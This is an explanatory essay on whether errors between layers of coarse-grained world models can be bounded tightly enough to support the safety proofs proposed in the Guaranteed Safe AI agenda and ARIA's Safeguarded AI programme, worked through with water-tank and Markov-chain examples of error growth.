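# Can errors in layered coarse-grained world models be bounded well enough for safety guarantees?

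## What is a layered world model, and what does a guarantee about it promise?

A world model is a mathematical description of the states a system can be in and how those states change, including in response to an agent's actions. World models of physical systems leave out almost all detail. An engineer designing an autopilot treats air as a smooth fluid rather than as molecules, and an air-traffic planner treats the whole aircraft as a moving point. A layered world model contains several such descriptions of one system, called layers, and rules for passing between them. Coarse-graining means moving from a detailed layer to one with fewer variables.

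Some researchers want AI systems in safety-critical roles to come with quantitative guarantees, ideally mathematical proofs, that they will not cause harm (for example, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2024). Nobody can carry out such a proof molecule by molecule, so in practice it would have to be done in a coarse layer of the world model. People could then safely rely on it in the physical world only if the errors between the layers were known and small.

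### One tank at four levels

A hundred-litre water tank with an electric heater stands in a room at 20 °C. An engineer can describe it in at least four ways.

| Layer | State | Dynamics | How to compute the state from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | Position and velocity of some 3 × 10²⁷ molecules | Laws of mechanics | (finest layer) |
| Temperature field | A temperature at every point in the water | Equation for the flow of heat | Average the molecules' kinetic energy over small regions |
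| Average temperature | One number | Heat in minus heat out | Average the field over the whole tank |
| Controller | "Safe", "warning" or "alarm" | A list of which label may follow which | Below 70 °C is "safe", 70 to 90 °C is "warning", above 90 °C is "alarm" |

The state of a layer is everything the layer records at one moment. Its dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the present state and any action, such as switching the heater on. The last column gives the abstraction maps, each of which assigns a coarse state to each detailed state. Many detailed states share one coarse state, which simplifies the model but can also introduce errors.

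Suppose *f* is one time step of the fine dynamics, *g* is one step of the coarse dynamics and α is the abstraction map. We can get a coarse prediction from a fine state *x* in two ways. We can step and then abstract, which gives α(*f*(*x*)), for example by running the detailed model for a minute and averaging the result. Or we can abstract and then step, which gives *g*(α(*x*)), for example by taking the average first and running the coarse model for a minute. The one-step error at *x* is the distance between the two predictions.

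Some invented numbers show how it arises. Suppose that the heater is off, the room is at 20 °C, and heat escapes only through the water's surface. In one minute, the average temperature falls by a thousandth of the gap between the top half of the tank and the room. In one tank all the water is at 60 °C, so the average falls by 0.04 degrees. In another, the warm water has risen, leaving the top half at 80 °C and the bottom half at 40 °C. Its average is also 60 °C, but it falls by 0.06 degrees. A coarse model that uses only the average must give the same answer for both tanks. If it predicts 0.04, it is right about the mixed tank and wrong by 0.02 degrees about the other. If it predicts 0.05, it is wrong by 0.01 degrees about each. A better equation for the average can't remove this error, because the average doesn't determine the temperature of the top half.

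If a stirrer keeps the two halves within 2 degrees of each other, the top half is never more than 1 degree from the average, and the one-step error is at most 0.001 degrees. This bound is proven, but it holds only while the stirrer is running. A layer's domain of validity is the range of conditions under which its approximations hold.

Degrees suit this example, but other layers need other measures of distance. Two labels, for instance, can only match or differ. When the dynamics are probabilistic, a common choice is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event.

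### Four kinds of link between layers

In an exact link, the two routes round the square always end at the same place. If the tank had perfect insulation, and warming its water by one degree took the same amount of heat at any temperature, the average would rise by a fixed amount for each minute of heating, however the heat was spread inside. Anything true of the average in the coarse model would then be exactly true of the average of the temperature field.

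A sound abstraction guarantees less. Its coarse model returns a set of allowed outcomes that always includes the true one. If the heater can raise the average temperature by at most half a degree a minute, a tank labelled "safe" will be "safe" or "warning" a minute later and cannot be in "alarm". If the controller checks every minute and cuts the power at "warning", the water then cools and never reaches "alarm". This proof uses three labels and holds for every average temperature they cover.

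The label layer is sound, but it raises false alarms. From 30 °C, the average temperature takes at least 80 minutes of heating to reach 70 °C, yet the label layer allows "warning" in the next minute because 30 °C and 69.9 °C have the same label. A model in which any label may follow any other would also be sound, but nobody could use it to prove anything useful.

The stirred tank is an example of approximation with a proven bound. Its coarse model predicts a single temperature, which is slightly wrong, and a theorem limits the error. A safety proof about the coarse model still holds in the finer layer if it leaves enough margin for the error, including any growth over many steps. A modeller can also make such a link sound by having the coarse model return every temperature within the bound of its prediction.

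Most links in working science and engineering are supported only by tests. An engineer compares the coarse model with a few hundred thermometer readings, finds no gap above 0.3 degrees and uses the model. The readings are good evidence about conditions like those during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a million miles of self-driving without an intervention suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but that this figure may no longer hold if human drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars.

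*Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists relationships that a future modelling language could state and verify. The list includes the three provable kinds: exact simulation, sound abstraction, and approximation with a bounded distance. The call suggests measuring the distance with a Hausdorff–Kantorovich metric, which gives the distance between two sets of probability distributions.

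### Where the error comes from

In the unmixed tank, the error came from a discarded variable, the difference between top and bottom. Three other sources of error would remain even if the coarse layer kept every variable that matters.

One source of error is the parameters. The engineer has to measure the rate of heat loss, and may get 0.0010 when the true value is 0.0012. Another is numerical solution. A computer solves the equation for the temperature field on a grid of points and in finite time steps, so it solves a slightly different equation. A third is the initial conditions, since one thermometer can't measure the tank's whole temperature field. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that initial conditions would be a problem even with perfect physics. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells, which have to be inferred from data because they don't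 follow from the laws of motion.

More computing power shrinks the numerical error, and better instruments shrink the errors in parameters and initial conditions. Neither reduces the error from discarded variables. To handle that error, the modeller must add variables back, restrict the domain of validity (as with the stirrer), or accept a wider set of outcomes.

The square compares the two models only with each other, not with the real tank. If the fine model has the wrong rate of heat loss and the coarse model inherits it, the two routes can agree perfectly while both drift away from the water's actual temperature. A chain of proven links can therefore show that a result holds in the finest layer, but trust in that layer has to come from measurement.

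### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by seventeen researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, uses "guaranteed safe AI" as the name for a family of approaches that share three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification, preferably as a certificate, which is evidence (such as a proof) that a simple program can check.

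In the formal version, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution describes ordinary chance, and using a set of them allows for Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possibilities but can't give their probabilities. For example, the tank's owner may have no idea how likely a neighbour is to open the hot tap, and can then require safety whether or not the neighbour opens it. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the AI system's rule for acting) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if it falls in a permitted range.

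This definition doesn't mention the physical world, so the verifier's guarantee is always relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. A Level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. It may even prove that the probability is zero, but that result holds only within the model. A separate requirement connects the model to the world. The model should cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification and, "if feasible", over-approximate them conservatively. Nearly all the difficulty with layers comes from that requirement.

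The choice of layer also limits what anyone can specify, because the world model must be detailed enough to express the danger. A tank that averages 65 °C may hold water at 90 °C in its upper half, so a model of the average temperature cannot represent the danger of scalding water at the outlet near the top. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract set of states can make verification easier while making predictions less accurate.

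They place strategies for building world models on a scale of how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models.
- Level 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full.
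- Level 4: models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification covers every possible world.

A single system can mix levels, with stronger models for its engineered parts and weaker ones for the people around it.

Level 4 is the most ambitious form of the layered world model. For the tank, it would mean a sound link from molecules to field, another from field to average, and another from average to labels. If every link is sound, the label layer is a sound abstraction of the molecules. This no longer follows if even one link rests on tests alone. The reason to trust the bottom layer is that present physics seems completely accurate within certain domains. Quantum gravity, for instance, appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. To rely on this, the specification would also have to require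 that the system never leaves those domains.

The paper defines a sound abstraction in a footnote as *f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*. Each side reads from left to right, so *f* is applied before *a* on the left side, and *a* before *g* on the right. (Many textbooks read ∘ the other way, which would make no sense here because *f* cannot act on what *a* produces.) The formula means that if the fine system takes a step and the result is then abstracted, the abstracted result must lie within what the coarse dynamics allow from the abstracted starting state. This is the square from the tank example with containment in place of equality. Because *a* is a relation, one detailed state may have several coarse descriptions. This is convenient near a threshold, where 69.99 °C could count as both "safe" and "warning".

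Dalrymple and colleagues name the immense computation such models require as a main challenge. To reduce it, they suggest combining approximate world models as modules, much as science treats a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. But an approximation is not a sound abstraction. When a physicist replaces molecules with a fluid, the result is usually a single very good answer, not a set of outcomes that provably contains the truth. Someone would have to prove an error bound for each such replacement and widen the model's set of outcomes to cover that error. Without those proofs, the stack may still be excellent science that experts have audited, but it belongs on Level 3.

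They also give a rule for getting from the model to the world. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proven safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and one step a minute, a proof that covers a full day guarantees only a 24 per cent chance of safety. The rule is even less useful for a coarse model that predicts a single average temperature. Such a model is wrong by some fraction of a degree at practically every step, so ε is close to 1 and the guaranteed probability is close to zero. The rule becomes useful if "wrong" means that the true temperature fell outside a range the model allowed, but someone must first establish how wide that range needs to be.

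One objection to the agenda is that the world may be too complex or chaotic for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a weaker model gives a weaker guarantee. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model merely makes explicit. Both replies are fair, but neither produces a bound. They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out dangerous plans, this would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because a plan can succeed with little long-range prediction if the planner keeps correcting course. A verifier also has to cover every route the system might take, rather than the single working route a planner needs.

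### ARIA's programme and its open question

The best-funded attempt to build the mathematics for such guarantees is probably ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million. In *Safeguarded AI*, its first director, David Dalrymple (2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" workflow. People and AI models together write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, with a state space and dynamics. Another AI model searches for a proof that a given system is safe in the mathematical model. A small trusted program checks the proof, and only a system that passes goes into use. His sample specification requires a less than one in ten thousand chance that the system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

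An appendix to the thesis lists problems for mathematicians. One is to find a proof system that can establish bounds on the probabilities of variables in a hybrid system, which mixes continuous quantities with discrete switches, as the tank and its controller do. The proofs should be able to "invoke abstractions and approximations that have certified error bounds". A follow-up question is whether this could extend to the approximations computers make when they solve partial differential equations, such as the one for the tank's temperature field.

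With such a system, the engineer could prove a theorem about the average temperature, attach a certificate that the average stays within 0.001 degrees a minute of what the field does, and obtain a checked theorem about the field. That would be valuable, but it is only half of what Level 4 needs. The question is how a proof might use certified bounds, assuming they exist. Finding those bounds for water, power grids or human cells is a problem for physics and numerical analysis.

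The revised *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) repeated the question but narrowed the ambition around it. It aimed at world models of Levels 2 to 4, which made sound abstraction of physics the top of a range. Dalrymple wanted early applications to be "predictable in principle", meaning not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions, although his candidate areas included weather prediction, an odd fit with that criterion. He also planned safeguards in case the model failed. Software would compare incoming data with the model during operation, and a backup policy with stronger guarantees would take over when the system could not verify its main one.

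The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the abilities the programme had meant to fund. ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part and extended the mathematical toolkit beyond the control of physical systems to software, hardware and more informal knowledge. Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as a leading candidate for a first demonstration.

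In May 2026 Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, set out a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. She kept the mathematical core: formal models that combine probability with Knightian uncertainty, specifications that bound the probability of harm, certificates, and monitoring during operation. The £18 million once meant for machine learning went to tooling. She dropped the aim of an international consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers, because she judged it less likely to come in time, and turned to making society more resilient. The applications now start with cybersecurity, with physical systems such as energy grids to follow as the tools mature.

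This order postpones the problem of layers. A program has discrete states that people designed, so a model of it can be exact, unlike any model of a water tank. For scientific models, such as those of the climate or epidemics, Ammann suggests that the target of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". Consistency is a weaker requirement, since the parts of a climate model can agree with one another and still be wrong about the climate.

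Her thesis refers readers to the 2024 call for the details of the theory but does not repeat the question about certified error bounds. As of August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page still lists a goal of the theory projects as being to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of applications. The projects it marks as active include one led by Fernando Rosas at the University of Sussex on world models built from "multi-scale compositional abstractions", and one led by Filippo Bonchi at the University of Pisa on "coalgebraic metrics", which are distances between the behaviours of systems. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

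## How do errors grow over time and from layer to layer?

A one-step error of 0.001 degrees applies to one minute in one tank. A safety claim has to cover days or years, and it usually depends on several layers, each with its own error. Two sums, one over time steps and one over layers, combine these errors into a single bound. Both sums often depend more on how strongly the system magnifies the errors than on how small the errors are.

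### Growth over time

Suppose the coarse model starts from the correct coarse state and then works only from its own predictions. Let *e*ₜ be the distance, after *t* steps, between its prediction and the coarse view of the finer model's state. Two numbers limit how fast this distance can grow. The coarse model's one-step error is at most *d*, and each step multiplies the distance between any two coarse states by at most *L*, the model's Lipschitz constant.

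Imagine that someone resets the coarse model to the correct state at step *t*. Its next prediction would be wrong by at most *d*. Without the reset, it starts from a state that is *e*ₜ away, so its next prediction differs from the corrected one by at most *L* × *e*ₜ. The new error is at most the sum of the two gaps:

*e*ₜ₊₁ ≤ *L* × *e*ₜ + *d*

Starting from zero, the error is at most *d* after one step, *d* + *Ld* after two, and *d* + *Ld* + *L*²*d* after three. After *T* steps:

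*e* ≤ *d* (1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᵀ⁻¹)

Each term is the error from one step, magnified by all the steps after it. If the starting state was wrong by *e*₀, that adds *L*ᵀ × *e*₀ to the bound. *SJEPA* (2026) includes this term in its version of the bound for learned models.

The table uses *d* = 0.001 in its second and third columns.

| *L* | Error bound after 100 steps | Steps for which the bound stays within 1 | The same with *d* = 0.0001 |
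|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | No limit | No limit |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.1 | 138 | 48 | 72 |

When *L* is below 1, the system is contracting: old errors shrink, and the bound never exceeds *d* / (1 − *L*). The stirred tank is contracting because a warmer tank loses heat faster, so the temperatures of two tanks that start out different converge. The numbers from the first section give *L* = 0.999 per minute. With *d* = 0.001, the predicted average is off by at most 0.76 degrees after a day and never by more than 1 degree.

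When *L* equals 1, the system is neutral, and errors add up at a steady rate. If the tank had perfect insulation and the engineer overestimated the heater's effect by 0.001 degrees a minute, the prediction would be 1.4 degrees too high after a day of heating, and the error would keep growing without limit as heating continued.

When *L* exceeds 1, the system is expanding. If the water were replaced with a liquid whose chemical reaction releases more heat as it warms, a difference of 1 degree between two tanks might grow to 1.01 degrees in a minute. The error bound would still be only 0.08 degrees after an hour, but after a day it would be about 167,000 degrees, which is useless.

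For an expanding system, the sum equals *d* (*L*ᵀ − 1) / (*L* − 1). Setting this equal to the largest tolerable error *E* and solving for *T* gives the horizon:

*T* = ln(1 + *E*(*L* − 1)/*d*) / ln *L*

Because *d* appears only inside a logarithm, better accuracy buys little. At *L* = 1.1, every tenfold reduction in *d* adds about 24 steps, so doubling the horizon from 48 steps to 96 takes a model a hundred times more accurate. (In turbulence, where errors grow fastest at the smallest scales, even this modest return can fail.)

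*L* measures error growth in the worst single step, while the Lyapunov exponent λ measures the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate over the long run. At that average rate, the horizon is roughly ln(*E*/*d*) / λ. A positive λ is the usual sign of chaos. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) notes that *L* above 1 is normal for chaotic systems and for robots that push or grasp objects.

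A model that predicts 100 minutes ahead in a single step never takes its own output as input, but *Beyond Myopic World Models* acknowledges that this only moves the difficulty, because the 100-minute rule is harder to get right than the one-minute rule. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several other remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

### Conditions and slack

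*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the same bound but requires the one-step error to be small only for the states and actions that the two runs visit. To give a guarantee, however, we have to know in advance which states those will be. For the tank, this means proving that the stirrer keeps running.

The proof also assumes that both models receive the same sequence of actions. If a controller instead chooses actions based on the state, its reactions become part of the dynamics and change *L*. A thermostat lowers *L* because it pulls different temperatures towards the same value, but a badly tuned controller can raise it.

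Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that when two models share a set of states, the bound can use the smaller of their stretch factors. Between layers, the bound has to use the coarse model's stretch factor, *L*. The two tanks that both averaged 60 °C cooled at different rates, so a tank's average temperature doesn't determine its next average, and the fine system, described only by its average, has no stretch factor to measure.

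Asadi and colleagues show that some linear systems reach the bound exactly, so it can't be improved in general. It may still be far too pessimistic for a particular system because, as *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) points out, it assumes that errors from different steps never cancel.

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, trained models to predict the state of 50-node networks and estimated a worst-case factor for error growth in each of seven network shapes. The factors ranged from 8.7 to 225 per step. Even the smallest would let an error grow about 10³⁰-fold in 32 steps. But the typical error hardly grew between steps 4 and 32, and it was lowest in the network with the largest factor. That result is useful to an engineer, but a safety proof needs an upper bound, and the only one available was far too large to help.

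### From layer to layer

In a model with a bottom, a middle and a top layer, the link between bottom and middle has a one-step error of at most *d*₁, and the link between middle and top has one of at most *d*₂. The sensitivity *S* of the abstraction map from middle to top is the largest factor by which the map can stretch a difference.

Suppose all three models take one step from matching states. The middle model's result is within *d*₁ of the bottom model's, and the map to the top turns this gap into at most *Sd*₁. The top model's prediction is within *d*₂ of the middle model's result, so its one-step error relative to the bottom is at most *Sd*₁ + *d*₂. Adding a layer with its own error *d*₃, reached by a map of sensitivity *S*′, makes the bound *S*′*Sd*₁ + *S*′*d*₂ + *d*₃. In general, the bound is the sum of the layers' errors, each multiplied by the sensitivity of every map above it.

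The same rule applies when a lower layer supplies a number instead of a state, as it often does in science. For the tank of reacting liquid, a molecular model predicts the reaction's energy barrier. A reaction model uses the barrier to predict the heat output, and a tank model uses the heat output to predict the final temperature.

| Layer | Its own error | Sensitivity of the maps above it | Contribution to the final error |
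|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 1 kJ/mol | 50 watts per kJ/mol, then 0.4 degrees per watt | 20 degrees |
| Reaction | 5 watts | 0.4 degrees per watt | 2 degrees |
| Tank | 1 degree | (none) | 1 degree |

The total is 23 degrees, and 20 come from the lowest layer. Halving the tank model's error would only reduce the total to 22.5 degrees, while halving the molecular error would reduce it to 13. Lowering an energy barrier by 1 kJ/mol speeds up a reaction about 1.5-fold at room temperature, so the sensitivity of 50 watts is realistic for a reaction that gives off 100 watts.

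When sensitivities are below 1, errors from lower layers shrink as they move up. No finite sensitivity exists at a threshold, such as the one between the controller's labels, because an error of any size can change the label if the temperature is close enough to the threshold. The label layer therefore needs sets of allowed outcomes or a safety margin.

The order of the two sums affects the bound. Suppose the middle layer is expanding with *L* = 1.1, the top layer is contracting with *L* = 0.9, both links have errors of 0.001 and *S* is 1. Following the middle layer for 100 steps and then mapping the result upwards gives a bound of about 138. Combining the two one-step errors into 0.002 first and then following only the top layer gives a bound of 0.02. Both bounds are valid, so we can use the smaller one.

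Chaos in a lower layer therefore doesn't rule out a good bound on a higher layer's error. The stirred water swirls unpredictably, but its average temperature is easy to predict. For such a bound to hold, though, the upper link's error must stay small in every state the water can reach. Proving this is often the hard part, because the top layer has discarded the variables that describe the swirls.

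The layer rule also assumes that influence runs only upwards. In many models it runs both ways, as when the controller switches the heater. Song and Cai prove that two kinds of error that feed each other grow faster than either would alone. Suppose that at each step, each layer's error becomes 0.9 of its previous size plus 0.2 of the other layer's error. If both errors start at 1, both become 1.1 a step later. The errors keep growing even though each layer would shrink its own error in isolation, so certifying each layer separately would miss the problem.

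### When do errors simply add?

A causal model predicts what happens when someone intervenes by setting one of its variables by hand. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) studied how the error changes when a modeller simplifies such a model twice.

In Rischel and Weichwald's example, two air conditioners with settings from 1 to 100 affect a room's temperature, which is also measured from 1 to 100. The first simplification removes one machine's influence on the temperature, and the second removes the other's. They set both machines to 100 and compared the models' predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The first simplification has an error of 0.22 and the second 0.39, but their combined error is 1.52. The original model gives a 39 per cent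 chance of a temperature above 1, and the final model gives about 1 per cent. (The paper prints 0.01 per cent, but its formulas give about 1.) They also show that with this measure, two simplifications with errors as small as you like can have a combined error as large as you like.

The problem comes from how the error is measured. With the Jensen–Shannon distance, which reflects how much one can learn from a sample about which of two models produced it, the two errors are 0.20 and 0.22 and the combined error is 0.37. Rischel and Weichwald prove that under this distance the combined error never exceeds the sum of the two errors. To compute the error of one simplification, they translate each high-level intervention into low-level ones, run the low-level model, translate the result back up and measure its distance from the high-level prediction. The error is the largest such distance over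 all interventions.

This theorem has no sensitivity factor because passing two models' outputs through the same map can't make the models easier to tell apart. But measures with this property ignore how far apart two outcomes are. Asadi and colleagues compare two models that randomly move a state left or right by slightly different fixed amounts. The total variation distance between their predictions is 1, the maximum, however small the difference. The Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, equals the difference between the two amounts. But Wasserstein errors add up without sensitivity factors only if the maps between layers don't stretch distances, as Rischel and Weichwald point out.

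Their framework also covers the gap between the finest model and the world. An experimenter chooses an intervention and flips a coin to decide whether to carry it out in reality or sample the result from the model. A second player sees the result and guesses which of the two it came from. The model's error against reality is measured by how well the best possible player can do. Once experiments have established this error for a reference model, the error of any simplification is at most the reference model's error plus the error introduced by simplifying, so bounding it requires no new experiments. Establishing the reference model's error is difficult in practice because it is the error for the worst intervention, and nobody can try them all.

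A model's error also depends on how people carry out an intervention. A model that replaces two kinds of cholesterol with their total may work well if doctors lower the total only through a few similar diets, but it may fail for a drug that lowers just one kind. For an AI system, an abstraction tested on ordinary human actions may likewise have a much larger error for unusual ones.

It is also not enough to check a model piece by piece. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) gives a three-variable counterexample in which the errors from the first to the second and from the second to the third are both zero, but the error from the first to the third is not. This can happen, for example, when the first variable also affects the third directly and a test that sets the second by hand averages over that effect.

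### Errors in probabilities

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect rewards, the corresponding bound over time is the simulation lemma. It limits the error from computing an agent's expected total reward in an imperfect model. The lemma goes back to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the best possible version.

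Suppose that in every state, the true and modelled probabilities for the next state differ by at most *e* in total variation distance. After one step, the two distributions overlap by at least 1 − *e*. Each further step keeps at least a fraction 1 − *e* of the remaining overlap, so after *n* steps the overlap is at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The bound has no stretch factor because the calculation treats any probability outside the overlap as completely wrong, which is the worst an error can be.

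The original lemma adds *e* at every step, so it soon counts more than 100 per cent of the probability as wrong. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, each step's reward is weighted at 99 per cent of the previous step's, and *e* is 0.02. The total reward can't exceed 100, yet the original lemma allows an error of 198. Lobel and Parr's bound is 66. It is exact when the agent stays in a rewarding state for ever in one world, but in the other falls with probability *e* at each step into a worthless state it can't leave.

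To analyze safety, one can add a "failed" state that the system never leaves. The probability of failure within *n* steps then differs between model and reality by at most 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If failure is provably impossible in the model, the real system stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

Dalrymple and colleagues use this rule, with ε in place of *e*, to apply conclusions about the model to the world. They give it in a footnote as "a very simple example". It assumes a fixed number of steps and some reason to believe that the limit ε holds, but they don't explain where that reason would come from.

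The multiplication in the footnote also relies on an unstated assumption that the limit ε holds at each step given that the model has been right so far. If the limit holds only for each step considered separately, errors at different steps might never occur in the same run, and the guarantee drops to 1 − *n*ε. For a thousand steps with ε at one in a thousand, the footnote's formula gives 37 per cent and the weaker one gives zero. Lobel and Parr avoid this problem by requiring their limit to hold in every state. In a layered model, that has to mean every fine state, including all those that share a coarse state.

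The rule still doesn't help a coarse model that predicts one exact temperature, for the reason given in the first section. The alternative is the Wasserstein distance. Asadi and colleagues prove that under this distance, the sum from the start of this section also holds for a class of probabilistic models. The formula then includes *L* again.

### Growth in separate directions

A single *L* describes the worst direction in which a system can drift, but most systems expand in some directions and contract in others. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) derives a separate bound for each direction. The theory concerns learned models with a built-in symmetry, meaning that when the situation is rotated or shifted, the prediction rotates or shifts with it.

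One of its theorems bounds how much the prediction error can differ between a situation and its rotated or shifted copy when the model respects the symmetry only approximately. In an expanding direction with Lyapunov exponent λ, the horizon grows like log(1/ε) / λ, where ε is the initial defect in the symmetry. In a neutral direction the defects add up linearly, and in a contracting direction they stay below a fixed level. Wang also constructs a case where a defect grows as fast as the theorem allows, so no general argument can extend the horizon in expanding directions.

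A more encouraging bound for coarse models applies to conserved quantities, such as energy. If the model changes such a quantity by at most η per step, its error in that quantity is at most *T* × η after *T* steps, however chaotic the rest of the system is.

The main high-dimensional experiment used Lorenz-96, a standard test system for chaos, with 40 variables arranged in a ring. Wang trained three kinds of neural network on the same data and computed all 40 Lyapunov exponents of each. The network with the ring's symmetry built in had a median score of 0.99 over ten runs, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the average. An ordinary network scored −1.38, and a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, scored −0.29. With 28 variables or fewer, the three were about equally good.

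The ordinary network's one-step predictions were excellent, but it overestimated the largest exponent about 3.4-fold. Testing a model's one-step error therefore doesn't show how fast its errors grow, so a guarantee needs separate evidence for *d* and for *L*.

The difference mattered in practice when a forecaster could observe the true state only a limited number of times. When the forecaster used the symmetric network's exponent to time its observations, the forecast error exceeded its limit in 10 per cent of steps (median over 20 runs). With the ordinary network's inflated exponent, the forecaster observed too often and ran out of observations early, and that figure rose to 63 per cent.

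These results come from small experiments on one or two graphics processors, and the exact version of the theory requires the real dynamics to have the symmetry, which is true of few real environments. The guarantee covers only whether errors are consistent across symmetric situations, so they can still be large in all of them. The 40-variable horizons are estimates. A stricter method from Wang derives a guaranteed horizon from the network itself, but it gave tight results only for especially regular kinds of chaos and gave no answer for Lorenz-96.

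Growth rates also don't help when the error is large from the start, because they only describe how long a small error stays small. This happened in a test on a much larger model, V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot world model from Meta with a billion-parameter encoder. The growth rate alone suggested that forecasts would stay within a tolerance of 0.2 for about nine steps, but on 40 recorded episodes with a real robot, the median error was already 0.63 after one step.

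Wang also tested whether observing the system on the schedule set by the horizon would keep it out of an unsafe region. The result was inconclusive because the controller was so weak that it failed about equally often on every schedule.

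## When can a coarse physical law be derived from a finer one with a proven error?

The bounds in the previous section assume a known one-step error *d*. Finding *d* for a physical system requires starting from the finer law and proving how far the coarse one can depart from it. Mathematicians have proved such bounds for a few kinds of system. Most of the proofs rely on scale separation, which means that the discarded variables vary much faster or on a much smaller scale than the ones the coarse model keeps.

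### Why scale separation helps

The water tank loses heat through its surface, which cools the top half, while the stirrer mixes the two halves. Suppose the average temperature is 60 °C and the stirrer removes a tenth of the difference between the halves every minute. Cooling adds 0.08 degrees to that difference each minute, so it settles at about 0.8 degrees, with the top cooler than the bottom. A coarse model that uses only the average temperature then has a one-step error of about 0.0004 degrees. With a stirrer ten times as fast, the difference would settle at 0.08 degrees and the error would be 0.00004 degrees. The error is proportional to the ratio of the mixing time to the cooling time.

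Starting with unevenly heated water adds little error, because even the slower stirrer soon mixes it. If the top begins at 80 °C and the bottom at 40 °C, the added error with that stirrer is only about 0.2 degrees.

Speed alone isn't enough, because the discarded variables must also settle into a condition that the retained ones determine. Suppose the water could circulate in either of two stable patterns, one with a warmer surface than the other. The average wouldn't determine which pattern the tank was in, so a model of the average would stay wrong however quickly the water settled into its pattern. (Turbulence has no gap between fast and slow variables at all, which makes it harder still.)

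### Merging the states of a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a system that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. The simplest way to coarse-grain one is to merge, or "lump", several states into one. This table gives invented hourly probabilities for a machine with four states.

| From | To idle | To busy | To pump fault | To valve fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
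| Idle | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Busy | 48.5% | 48.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Pump fault | 9% | 9% | 82% | 0% |
| Valve fault | 9% | 9% | 0% | 82% |

An engineer wants a model with only two states, "working" (idle or busy) and "broken" (either fault). Merging the faults causes no error, because a machine with either fault has an 18 per cent chance of working an hour later. Merging idle and busy causes some error, because an idle machine has a 1 per cent chance of breaking and a busy one has a 3 per cent chance. If the coarse model uses 2 per cent for both, its one-step error in total variation distance is at most 0.01.

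To bound the error over many steps, we also need the coarse model's stretch factor *L*. In the coarse model, a working machine has a 98 per cent chance of working an hour later and a broken one has an 18 per cent chance. Any difference between two starting probabilities therefore shrinks to 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.8 of its size each hour. With *d* = 0.01 and *L* = 0.8, the sum from the previous section becomes:

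error after *n* hours ≤ 0.01 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) / 0.2

This is 0.045 after ten hours and never more than 0.05.

The actual error is much smaller. If the machine is working now, it is equally likely to be idle or busy, whatever it did in the previous hour. The 2 per cent chance of a breakdown is therefore exact from the second hour on. If the machine starts idle, the coarse model is off by 0.01 after one hour and by 0.0013 after ten.

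If the machine instead stays idle until it breaks and returns to idle after every repair, it is broken 5.3 per cent of the time in the long run, but the coarse model still predicts 10 per cent. The error of 0.047 almost reaches the bound. Both machines have the same bound because the calculation uses only the probabilities of moving between the merged groups. Proving a tighter bound for the original machine requires a result about how fast it switches within a group, which is again scale separation.

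*Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (Michel and Siegle, 2024) extends the theory behind such calculations. It bounds how much the error can grow at each step in discrete-time chains and how fast it can grow in continuous-time chains. The same bounds limit how far an approximate long-run distribution is from being stationary, meaning unchanged by a further step.

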